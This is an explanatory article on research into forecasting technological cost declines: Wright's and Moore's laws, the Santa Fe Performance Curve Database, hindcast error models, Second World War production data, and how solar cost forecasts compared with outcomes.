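# Santa Fe Institute research on forecasting technological progress: Wright's law, Moore's law and the Performance Curve Database

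## Wright's law, Moore's law and the Santa Fe database

Many manufactured goods get cheaper to make over time, often by a roughly steady percentage each year. Engineers and economists use two simple rules to describe this decline. Wright's law relates cost to the total amount produced so far, and Moore's law, in its general form, relates it to time. From about 2010, researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, a private research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems, gathered the cost histories of dozens of technologies, from transistors to beer, to find out how well such rules predict future costs.

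In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) measured progress by unit cost, the inflation-adjusted cost or price of one unit of a technology, such as one transistor or one watt of solar capacity. They conceded that this measure is crude. It leaves out a computer's speed, storage capacity and appearance, for example, but it can be applied to chips, chemicals and power plants alike.

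### Airplanes in 1936, chips in 1965

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes". According to a 1960s US Air Force thesis, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, his hypothesis concerned the average labour cost per airplane over all the airplanes built so far. Early studies of this kind found that cost fell by about 20 percent each time the number built doubled. The aircraft industry came to call this pattern the "Eighty Per Cent Curve" or the "Minus One-third Curve", and RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* gives both names. They describe nearly the same curve, since 2 to the power of minus one-third is 0.79.

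(Later writers usually apply the rule to the cost of the latest unit and not to the running average. For the percentage this hardly matters. If the average falls as a power of the number built, then after the first few units the cost of the latest one falls as the same power, at a lower level.)

In *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, Asher (1956) questioned whether the curve was a straight line on logarithmic scales, as the industry assumed. In the 1960s the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, observed the same effect in various industries and concluded that it held for the production of any good, according to Rubina Zadourian's thesis *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024). The consultants called it the experience curve.

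In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noted that the number of components on an integrated circuit had been doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the interval to two years. MIT News gives 18 months, while *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives two years for transistor counts and 18 months for the speed of computation. Smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper per computation, so people soon applied the name "Moore's law" to much more than transistor counts. Other researchers then found exponential improvement in products unrelated to computing, mostly at far slower rates.

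### The two laws in general form

Let x be cumulative production, meaning all units made up to a given date. Wright's law is then

cost = B·x^(−w)

and the generalised Moore's law, with t for time in years, is

cost = B·e^(−mt)

The constant B sets the starting level and has a different value in each formula. The exponent w and the rate m vary by technology. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by the fraction 1 − 2^(−w), called the learning rate. An exponent of one-third gives a learning rate of about 21 percent, the old figure for aircraft. Under Moore's law, cost falls each year by the fraction 1 − e^(−m), which is close to m when m is small.

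The usual interpretation of Wright's law is "learning by doing". Cumulative production is a proxy for effort, on the assumption that an industry learns more as it produces more and never loses what it has learned. In this general form of Moore's law, progress depends only on time, regardless of spending on factories or research.

The two laws predict different costs once production stops growing. If an industry shuts down for a decade, Wright's law implies that cost stays the same, while Moore's law implies that it keeps falling at its usual rate. If the industry makes the same number of units every year, cumulative production grows linearly, and under Wright's law the yearly fall in cost shrinks to about w divided by the number of years since the start. With w at one-third, that is 3.3 percent in the tenth year and 0.3 percent in the hundredth. The difference matters to a government considering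 a subsidy for a new technology. If greater production causes costs to fall, as Wright's law suggests, buying more units now makes later units cheaper. If only time matters, the government may as well wait.

Some prices follow neither law. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, traced American coal power from 1882 to 2006 and found that the price of coal rose and fell with no long-term trend. They had reason to expect this, because coal is a traded commodity and traders could easily profit from a predictable price trend. The cost of building coal plants behaved more like the cost of a technology and fell until 1970. It then rose for twenty years, at least partly because of pollution controls.

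### Sahal's identity

In 1979 Devendra Sahal noticed that the two laws can be the same law in disguise. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g:

x = A·e^(gt)

Solving for time gives t = ln(x/A)/g. Put this into Moore's law, and time drops out:

cost = B·e^(−m·ln(x/A)/g) = B·(x/A)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law, with the exponent

w = m/g

Solar panels make a good worked example. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, used 41 years of data on photovoltaic modules. Cost fell at a rate of 0.121 a year and cumulative production grew at 0.318 a year. The identity gives w = 0.121/0.318 = 0.38, and 1 − 2^(−0.38) is 0.23, so each doubling of cumulative production cut cost by about 23 percent. The calendar gives the same answer. At a growth rate of 0.318, cumulative production doubles every 2.2 years, and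 in 2.2 years a cost falling at 0.121 a year drops by 23 percent. (Lafond and colleagues call this 23 percent a "progress ratio", a term that other writers keep for the share of the cost that remains after a doubling, here 77 percent.)

They also estimated w directly from the yearly changes in cost and cumulative production, and got 0.380. The two estimates are not always this close. The table compares the ratio m/g with the directly estimated exponent for five of the technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied.

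| Technology | Cost decline, m | Growth of cumulative production, g | m/g | Exponent w, estimated directly | Learning rate from w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Beer | 0.036 | 0.146 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 15% |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |
| Milk | 0.020 | 0.007 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 83% |

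Wind turbines deviate from the identity because it is exact only for steady growth, and their cumulative production grew unevenly. Milk has a learning rate of 83 percent, but its cumulative production grows by only 0.7 percent a year and so takes about a century to double. A high learning rate alone therefore implies little about how fast a technology is getting cheaper. The "cost" of milk in this dataset is actually a measure of performance, and its high exponent is due in large part to how Lafond and colleagues estimated the milk produced before records began.

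The identity also makes it hard to tell which law is true. If cost fell purely with time and production had no effect on it, a plot of cost against cumulative production would still show a clean Wright's law, with a plausible learning rate, as long as production grew exponentially. Likewise, if cost depended only on cumulative production, exponential growth in production would make cost appear to follow Moore's law. Only technologies whose production grows unevenly or stops growing can be used to distinguish the two. Nagy was more optimistic in an undated talk abstract, which presented "Sahal's Law" as a framework that could reconcile the two camps.

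### The researchers

Béla Nagy built the database at the Santa Fe Institute with several collaborators, including J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist there, and Jessika Trancik, an energy technology researcher who had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by 2010 but kept a Santa Fe affiliation. The three wrote an earlier paper on long runs of computing data, *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), with John Paul Gonzales, also of the institute. Quan Bui of St. John's College in Santa Fe joined the three for the 2013 paper. The US National Science Foundation funded that paper, with partial support from Boeing.

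By then Farmer also had a post at the University of Oxford, where he worked with the economist François Lafond at the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET). Their collaboration produced the papers of 2015 and 2017, which draw mostly on Santa Fe data. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of research at INET, and the Santa Fe Institute's own press has also published it as a book chapter.

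### What is in the database

Before the database existed, forecasters typically fitted a curve to one technology's past data and extended it. The results could depend heavily on the curve's slope. Slides from a Santa Fe Institute summer school cite a 2003 estimate of the investment needed to make a new technology as cheap as coal: $30 billion if each doubling leaves 75 percent of the old cost, $60 billion at 80 percent and $300 billion at 85 percent. A 2006 study published curves for solar panels with values of 74 and 83 percent. Among the field's problems, the slides also list a lack of testing on data outside the fitted sample and the mixing of prices with costs.

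The Performance Curve Database was an attempt to improve on earlier work by pooling data on many technologies. Nagy and colleagues took the data from research articles, government reports, market research and other published sources. For the 2013 test, they used every series they could find that kept the same functional unit throughout and recorded both cost (or price) and production for at least ten years without a gap. This gave them 62 datasets, between 10 and 39 years long, in four groups: chemicals, hardware, energy and other.

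Farmer and Lafond later removed near-duplicates and added a few series from elsewhere, such as the cost of DNA sequencing, to arrive at 66 technologies. They classified 43 of these as chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium and magnesium, and only four as hardware: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes.

Chemicals make up so much of the data because of a single book, which the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Its series end that year, just before the oil shock of 1973, so they omit the years that would have been a hard test of any steady downward trend for products made from oil.

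The measurements also have weaknesses. Most of the series track costs, but some track prices, which can fall because profit margins shrink even if production costs don't. What counts as a unit also changes over time. A television set from the end of a series is much better than one from the beginning, so the price per set understates progress. A transistor in a modern chip has little in common with the separate component of the 1950s. Even a kilowatt-hour of electricity, a very stable unit, has become cleaner and safer to generate, which adds to its cost.

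Farmer and Lafond argue that flaws like these make their results a lower bound, since cleaner data would very likely give better forecasts. This is plausible for noise but less convincing for selection bias. Many of the series come from published studies of experience curves, and people mostly draw these curves when costs have fallen. Nagy and colleagues hoped that including many independent datasets would make the biases random instead of systematic, but adding more series from the same literature does not remove a bias that the whole literature shares. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that a strong sample bias is likely and that it limits how far their results apply to other technologies. They also suspect that the classic 20 percent learning rate results from such selection.

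Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant improvement in 13 of the database's 66 series, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. They excluded these from their forecasting tests because they were interested in technologies that improve. Their results therefore apply to technologies already known to be getting cheaper, and can't be used to predict whether a new technology's costs will fall.

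It is unclear whether the original Santa Fe website still works, and there is little sign that anyone maintains the collection. The easiest version to find is Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023), a public copy of Farmer and Lafond's series that was still online in July 2026. Its figures end in 2013. A successor is planned under Farmer at INET Oxford, which describes a new programme to build a data resource on technological change, covering energy and artificial intelligence, that Our World in Data will host.

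The old database made large-scale hindcasting possible. Hindcasting means choosing a past date, making a forecast using only data from before that date, and comparing the forecast with what happened. Repeating this for every possible starting year and many technologies shows how large a method's errors would have been for someone who had relied on it at the time.

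## 2013 to 2022: does cost fall with time or with production?

Nagy and colleagues used their database to hindcast the costs of 62 technologies with six laws from the earlier literature. In the table, t is the year, x is cumulative production, q is the current year's production, and a, b and c are constants that differ by law and by technology.

| Law | What unit cost depends on | Formula for the logarithm of cost |
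|---|---|---|
| Moore | Time | a·t + b |
| Wright | Cumulative production | a·log x + b |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year | a·log(x − q) + b |
| Goddard | The current year's production | a·log q + b |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | The current year's production and earlier cumulative production | a·log q + c·log(x − q) + b |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | a·t + c·log x + b |

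Under Goddard's law, progress comes only from economies of scale, so an industry's past output doesn't affect its progress. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combine Goddard's law with Wright's, and the economist William Nordhaus combines Moore's with Wright's.

For each hindcast, Nagy and colleagues fitted the constants by least squares and recorded the difference between the logarithms of the actual and forecast costs. For the laws that depend on production, they used the actual production figures for the target year, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

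### How large the errors were

Errors grow with the forecast horizon, and forecasts from neighbouring years tend to miss in the same direction, so a plain average of the errors would be misleading. After trying many alternatives, Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the error's size grew roughly in a straight line:

√|log error| = α + β·(years ahead)

They fitted this model to 37,745 errors from five of the laws, about 7,500 per law. They treated each technology's adjustments to α and β as random draws from one common distribution, which reduced the number of free parameters from 620 to 16. Across the five laws, α was between 0.16 and 0.19 and β between 0.024 and 0.028.

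The errors are in base-10 logarithms. With α at 0.175 and β at 0.025, the root error after ten years is 0.425. Its square is 0.18, and 10 to the power of 0.18 is 1.5, so a typical ten-year forecast is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. At twenty years the factor is 2.9. A one-year forecast typically misses by about 10 percent, partly because it starts from the fitted trend line and not from the last known cost.

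The twenty-year figure has the weakest support because researchers need a series longer than twenty years to test a forecast that far ahead. The four longest series were for aluminium, magnesium, memory chips and transistors.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Moore's errors grew slightly faster with the forecast horizon, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Goddard's law was significantly worse at short horizons. The errors of the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen law grew significantly faster than Wright's, probably because its extra constant made it prone to overfitting, which means it fit noise in short data series and projected it forward. Nordhaus's law was even more prone to overfitting. It fit past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

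Goddard's law was still not much worse than the others. Nagy and colleagues inferred that economies of scale account for much of the predictability and that learning contributes some of the rest. The inference is tentative because annual production rarely fell much in their data, so current and cumulative production mostly rose together and their effects are hard to separate.

Differences in forecast error between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

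### Why the two laws nearly tied

Sahal's identity, w = m/g, may explain the close result. For each of the 62 technologies, Nagy and colleagues separately estimated Wright's exponent w, the rate of cost decline m and the growth rate of cumulative production g. When they plotted w against m/g, the points fell close to the line of equality.

The identity is true by algebra, so this plot doesn't really test it. Nagy and colleagues found that its conditions hold in practice. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, though the fit ranged from very good to rather poor. They concluded that their database had too few exceptions to distinguish the two laws. But they suspected that Moore's law would do worse over longer periods, because long runs of computing data show progress speeding up.

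Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies in a 2018 journal paper. They usually estimated the exponent from only six years of data and forecast up to twenty years ahead. As before, Wright's law was only slightly better, even though its forecasts used actual future production. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount. Wright's advantage was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. Neither of the Santa Fe comparisons supports the finding of a smaller test by Alberth (2008) that experience curves were vastly superior to a time trend.

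Lafond and colleagues also worked out why cumulative production grows so smoothly. Adding up many years of output dilutes the effect of any one good or bad year. If production grows at an average rate g, with random yearly swings of standard deviation σ, then the swings in the growth of cumulative production have a standard deviation of about

σ·√tanh(g/2)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is close to g/2 when g is small. If production grows by 10 percent a year with swings of 10 percentage points, the swings in cumulative growth are only about 2.2 points. For beer, the measured swings were 9.1 points for production and 1.6 for cumulative production. A series this smooth is hard to tell apart from the calendar.

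Smooth growth in cumulative production also removes the main advantage Wright's law could have over Moore's law. If Wright's law is true, uneven growth helps a forecaster estimate its exponent precisely, because it shows how cost responds to faster and slower accumulation. With perfectly steady growth, the expected errors of the two laws are identical.

Some of the smoothness may be artificial. Most series begin long after the product was invented, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how much the industry had produced before the records started. They assumed production had grown exponentially until then, at the average rate of the recorded years. This assumption sets the first year's growth in cumulative production equal to that average.

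### Does production cause costs to fall?

Forecasters can use either law if both predict about equally well, but the case for subsidies depends on production causing costs to fall. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned against treating learning curves as evidence of this. One reason is that lower costs can also raise production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

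Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out Nordhaus's model. Suppose that cost falls at a rate r a year for reasons unrelated to production, and that production has a true learning exponent v. Demand would grow at a rate d a year if prices stayed the same, and each 1 percent fall in price raises it by a further ε percent. If production grows exponentially, a plot of cost against cumulative production will then show an exponent of

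w = (r + v·d) / (d + ε·r)

This equals the true exponent v only in special cases, such as when r is zero. Suppose there is no learning, so v is zero, and that cost falls at 5 percent a year, demand grows at 10 percent a year at constant prices, and ε is 1. Production then grows at 15 percent a year, and w is 0.05/0.15, or one-third. The plot shows a learning rate of 21 percent, very close to the classic figure for aircraft. But because there is no learning, a subsidy that doubled production would not lower the cost.

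Including both time and cumulative production in a regression usually fails to show which one matters, because the two move together so closely. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, some of Nordhaus's estimated learning exponents changed more than tenfold when he added a time trend. The same difficulty probably explains why his combined law produced such poor forecasts in 2013. Even if a regression could separate the two effects, ruling out reverse causation would still require changes in production that have nothing to do with cost.

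Technologies that improved with little production are further evidence against the view that production alone drives progress. Funk and Magee (2015) found rapid improvement in technologies that had not yet been produced commercially. Magee and colleagues (2016) found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience did not grow exponentially, although they measured experience by patents per year rather than units made. These findings show that production isn't necessary for progress, but they don't show how much it contributes once a product is on sale.

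### American war production as a natural experiment

During the Second World War, the US government ordered enormous quantities of weapons, largely regardless of price. Orders surged, levelled off and then fell, so production did not grow exponentially. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer saw this as a chance to solve both problems.

Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and dropped sharply by the following spring. The hours of labour per car kept falling more or less continuously, as one would expect if cumulative production matters more than current production. But a time trend would also predict this, so separating the effects of time and production required many products with different histories.

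They assembled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, for 124 combinations of aircraft and plant, five types of ship and 23 Ford products. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contains price indices for army contracts. Their preferred regression relates the change in log cost to the change in log cumulative production, plus a constant for the time trend. The learning rates in the table are calculated from their estimated exponents of 0.217, 0.055 and 0.106.

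| Data | Average monthly change in cost | Learning rate, allowing for a time trend | Monthly change due to the time trend | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours: aircraft, ships, Ford products | −6.6% | 14% | −2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs: 523 military products | −0.8% | 4% | −0.4% | 60% |
| Army contract prices | −0.8% | 7% | −0.4% | 54% |

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer concluded that experience and the time trend contributed roughly equally. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), uses the phrase "roughly similar proportions". The estimated shares range from a third to three-fifths. The regressions also show that a simple experience curve can exaggerate learning. Leaving out the time trend raised the exponent from 0.055 to 0.098 for the 523 products and from 0.106 to 0.189 for contract prices.

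The finding that both factors matter is more secure than the equal split between them, but the contract prices support even that finding only weakly. In the preferred regression for these prices, neither experience nor the time trend was statistically significant. In the *Online Appendix* (2021), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer let each branch of the army have its own time trend, and the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared. For labour hours, using the previous month's cumulative production instead of the current month's halved the estimated exponent, from 0.217 to 0.109, but it was still clearly different from zero.

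They also had to estimate how much of each product Americans had made before the war. For aircraft, they could compare about 60,000 planes built before the war with 300,000 built during it, but for some categories they had little evidence. If their estimates of prewar production were all twenty times too high, the time trend would account for the entire fall in contract prices. Errors of a factor of two would make little difference, and the researchers think a systematic error of more than a factor of five is very unlikely.

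### Were wartime orders really independent of cost?

The experiment works only if the military did not favour the products and factories whose costs were falling fastest. This is easy to believe for the war effort as a whole. In 1943 an official review board wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory", and from March 1942 speed of delivery was the first criterion for placing a contract. But Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer concede that an efficient firm could expect repeat orders, and that the government may have preferred the cheaper of two similar planes.

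In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) found that this is a serious problem in individual factories. In monthly records for 204 combinations of aircraft model and plant, production lines with more cumulative output had already been more productive during the preceding twelve months. The military evidently sent orders to plants it expected to deliver, so part of the wartime learning curve reflects good plants getting more work. This casts most doubt on the labour-hours data, since 124 of the 152 series come from aircraft plants. It matters less for the other two datasets, which mostly follow whole products or branches of the army.

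To get around the problem, Ilzetzki relied on the fact that officials considered productivity when choosing which plant should build a bomber, but chose between bombers, fighters and transport planes on strategic grounds. Demand for fighters surged in 1943, for example, once it was clear that bombers needed escorts. Ilzetzki therefore predicted each line's orders from the output of all other lines making the same broad type of aircraft. An extra 1 percent of demand raised output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year, and output relative to labour and capital combined rose by a similar amount. The gains were larger in plants that were already using their capacity intensively. These plants adopted assembly-line methods, bought in more parts and worked to reduce absenteeism. The version published in 2024 reports the same pattern.

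Ilzetzki's finding is better evidence than the learning curves that demand can make production more efficient, but it supports Wright's law less strongly. After Ilzetzki controlled for current production, the effect of cumulative production was very short-lived. Ilzetzki cautions that the two effects are hard to separate and that the result would also fit learning followed by rapid forgetting. Both readings conflict with the assumption that an industry keeps everything it has learned. If gains depend on current demand, a subsidy might have to continue to keep costs low, whereas under Wright's law a single burst of production lowers costs permanently.

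Earlier studies of single wartime products also conflict with a simple learning story. Mishina (1999) found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle stopped growing when production slowed, the opposite of what happened with Ford's armoured car. Thompson (2001) attributed most of the improvement in building Liberty cargo ships to additional capital equipment. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer reply that the B-17 result does not generalise across their data, and they do not claim to know whether experience works through practice, investment or research. They also note that wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, while many experience curves that matter for policy today cover a succession of new designs.

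### Design complexity

Experience lowers the cost of some products much more than others, and a 2011 model by McNerney, Farmer, Redner and Trancik may explain why. In the model, engineers improve a product by trial and error, changing one part and keeping the change if it lowers the cost. In a complex design, changing one part forces changes to others, and engineers keep the changes only if they lower the combined cost of those parts. Such improvements are rarer, so complex products have lower learning rates. Each success also makes the next one harder to find, because a cheap part is harder to improve on than an expensive one. Cost therefore falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and it follows Wright's law if the number of attempts rises in proportion to production. But attempts could also come from laboratory research, which would fit the progress that Funk and Magee found before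 commercial production began.

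## 2016 onward: how wrong will a forecast be?

A government or company that relies on a cost forecast needs to know how far off it could be. Nagy and colleagues estimated typical errors in 2013, but they chose their error formula because it fit the hindcasts. In a paper published in 2016, Farmer and Lafond instead derived the errors from a simple model of how costs change each year, then checked the result against historical data. Their method produces a distributional forecast, which gives the probability of each range of future costs.

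### From a trend line to a random walk

In their 2013 hindcasts, Nagy and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost and extended it. This treats every deviation from the line as temporary. If a shortage makes solar panels expensive this year, the method still predicts that next year's price will be back on trend. Solar costs had risen before 2009, when the data end, so the published solar forecast starts with a sharp drop in its first year.

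Farmer and Lafond replaced the line with a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of cost, then

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

Here μ is the drift, which is negative for an improving technology, and n is a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the volatility. Later years never undo a shock, so a forecast starts from the latest cost and adds the average yearly change for each of the τ years ahead:

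forecast of y = y(now) + μ·τ

This was more accurate on average than the trend line, especially a year or two ahead.

The forecaster estimates the drift μ and the volatility K from the last m yearly changes in y. The drift is the average of these changes, and the volatility is their standard deviation. Only two data points affect the drift, because the intermediate values cancel, leaving the latest y minus the y of m years ago, divided by m. If the changes are −0.15, −0.05, −0.20, 0 and −0.10, the drift is −0.10 and the volatility is 0.08.

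### Why errors grow

Even a forecaster who knew the true drift would miss the shocks still to come. Each adds K² to the variance of the error, so τ years add K²τ. The forecaster also has the drift slightly wrong. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies this variance by τ². Together,

error variance = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

In the example, with five yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the bracket is 10 + 20 = 30. Two-thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about the drift. One standard deviation of the forecast error is a factor of about 1.5 in cost. With 33 yearly changes the bracket would be 13, but no amount of past data could bring it below 10.

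The volatility is also an estimate, and a poor one when there are few data points. Errors divided by the estimated volatility therefore follow Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve. When the volatility is estimated from five changes, the expected square of this scaled error is twice what it would be if the volatility were known.

If the model is right, dividing each error by K·√(τ + τ²/m) puts the errors of a three-year forecast for beer and a fifteen-year forecast for memory chips on the same distribution. This let Farmer and Lafond pool thousands of rescaled errors, even though many of the series have only 15 or 20 data points, too few to test on their own.

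### Correlated shocks

The simple version predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. One reason is that shocks tend to persist, so an unusually good year makes another good year more likely. Part of this persistence may come from the data, since most of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging makes successive changes look related even when they aren't.

Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's shock include a fraction θ of the previous year's new shock. The error variance becomes

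K²·[−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)·(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

This formula reduces to the earlier one when θ is zero. At 0.63, the value they chose, the variance nearly doubles when the forecast horizon and the past record are both long. They left the central forecast unchanged because using the correlation to adjust it improved accuracy by only a few percent.

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on the 53 technologies in their collection that were significantly improving. They made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each based on only the latest five yearly changes. Many of these forecasts overlap and so share the same shocks. To allow for this, they simulated thousands of artificial datasets of the same shape and checked how often chance alone produced deviations as large as the real ones.

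With θ at 0.63, the model closely matched the average squared error from the third year to the twentieth and slightly underestimated it for the first two years. The rescaled errors roughly followed the predicted distribution. Using longer past records, up to 16 years, reduced the errors about as much as the formula implied, which suggests that each technology's drift was fairly stable. Randomly removing half the technologies did not change the pattern.

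Faster-improving technologies were also more volatile. Neoprene rubber had a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.02, while DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern. They suggested that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid progress may amplify fluctuations.

### The solar module forecast

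Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. For 2024, eleven years ahead, the median forecast is 0.82·e^(−1.1), or $0.27. The variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.77 in the logarithm of price, or a factor of 2.2 in price. The table shows the same calculation for three dates, in 2013 dollars per watt.

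| Year | Median | One standard deviation (68% range) | Two standard deviations (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.41 | $0.23 to $0.73 | $0.13 to $1.30 |
| 2024 | $0.27 | $0.13 to $0.59 | $0.06 to $1.28 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05 to $0.42 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

The forecast gave a 5 percent chance that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. It also implied an even chance that, by 2024, solar would become cheaper than a rival technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not improving.

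Module prices fell faster than the median forecast. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Power Generation Costs 2020 Summary*, a complete large solar plant cost $0.88 per watt in 2020, or about $0.79 in 2013 dollars, so a whole plant cost less per watt than the modules alone had in 2013. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) multiplied module prices by 2.5 to compare them with the cost of whole systems. By that rough rule, modules cost about $0.32 per watt in 2020, somewhat below the median forecast of $0.41.

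By late 2024, Chinese manufacturers were exporting solar modules for roughly 10 cents a watt, or about 7 cents in 2013 dollars. That is below the forecast's 68 percent range but just inside its 95 percent range. It is a spot price from a glutted market, and American buyers paid much more, so an average price would be closer to the forecast. Either way, the forecast correctly predicted that prices would fall but underestimated how fast. A single outcome can't show whether its probabilities were right.

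### The solar electricity forecast

Nagy and colleagues had used their own version of Moore's law to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. For 2020 they expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a range of 3 to 12. The range shows the typical size of an error, so a result outside it would not have been very surprising.

*Solar on Every Home?*, from the American electricity industry group SEPA, puts the cost of residential solar power in the United States at 52 cents in 2010 and 15.1 cents in 2017. By early 2020, residential systems were 93 percent of the way to an unsubsidised target of 10 cents, according to *Documenting a decade of cost declines for PV systems*, from the US government energy laboratory NLR. Measured from 52 cents, that puts the cost at about 13 cents, or 11 cents in 2010 dollars. The central forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about 1.8, close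 to the factor of two that Nagy and colleagues had called typical.

Costs in the cheapest markets were closer to the forecast. PV Tech's *Wave of research bolsters case of renewable investments in post-COVID era* gives IRENA's 2019 range for residential and commercial rooftop systems combined as 6.3 to 26.5 cents. Large solar plants also came closer. Nagy and colleagues put the cost of these plants at about two-thirds of the residential figure, which implies 4 cents in 2020. IRENA reports a global average of 5.7 cents, or a little under 5 cents in 2010 dollars.

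Home solar electricity thus got cheaper more slowly than forecast, while modules got cheaper faster. Farmer and Lafond had warned that the other parts of a solar power system were not getting cheaper as quickly as the modules. The cost of electricity also depends on sunshine, interest rates and local installation costs. For 2030, Nagy and colleagues forecast 2 cents for residential systems, with a range of 0.4 to 11. SEPA reports that the American laboratory estimated home systems might reach 9 cents by then.

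Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar production, without error bars, and found that solar could supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. That estimate was far too high, as solar supplied less than a tenth in 2025. They had cautioned that production is more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend.

### What the error bars leave out

The most serious limit is how the technologies were chosen. Farmer and Lafond decided which ones to exclude by testing each full series for improvement, including the years that their hindcasts then predicted. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would pass. The excluded series for nuclear electricity, for example, rose at a rate of 0.13 a year. Nordhaus similarly warned in Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors* that such laws work almost by definition only for technologies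 that survive. The error bars are probably too narrow for a new technology.

The value of θ is also less certain than the close fit suggests. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones, so the close fit is partly a result of that choice. When they estimated θ from the individual series and averaged the results, they got only 0.25, and their tests rejected that value. Short series give poor estimates of θ, which may explain the gap, but the higher value may also compensate for something the model lacks, such as occasional changes in drift. The fit is still some evidence for 0.63, because a single value matched the errors at twenty horizons, but a test on new data would be stronger evidence.

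Progress tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years. This bias is uncertain because fewer technologies have records long enough to test it. If it is real, forecasts for the 2040s or 2050s should put more weight on higher costs than the formula does.

### Comparison with experts

Most technology forecasts come from asking experts, so it is natural to compare models' forecasts with theirs. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) did this for six energy technologies. They used Wright's and Moore's laws to forecast 2019 costs from various past years, then compared these forecasts and the experts' with the actual costs. The models' ranges included the actual costs more often, and their medians were closer. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than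 the models, which looks like overconfidence given their record.

Both approaches underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, cautions that the study covered one period and a group of related technologies. Six technologies that all benefited from the same boom in clean energy provide much less evidence than six independent cases would.

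Social pressure may keep experts from predicting large cost declines. The climate researcher Ajay Gambhir says in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80 percent fall in ten years. But experts aren't always too pessimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

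For technologies with little history, experts may be more useful if they are instead asked how complex a design is and how much customisation it needs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and colleagues that uses experts' answers to these questions to choose a plausible range of learning rates. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with historical costs by 83 to 100 percent.

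### Use in energy scenarios

The largest application so far is the 2022 study by Way, Farmer and colleagues on the cost of replacing fossil fuels. They forecast the costs of solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water) using the Wright's law version of the method, which Lafond and colleagues had developed. For coal, oil and gas they used a model in which prices fluctuate around a constant level, as they have for more than a century.

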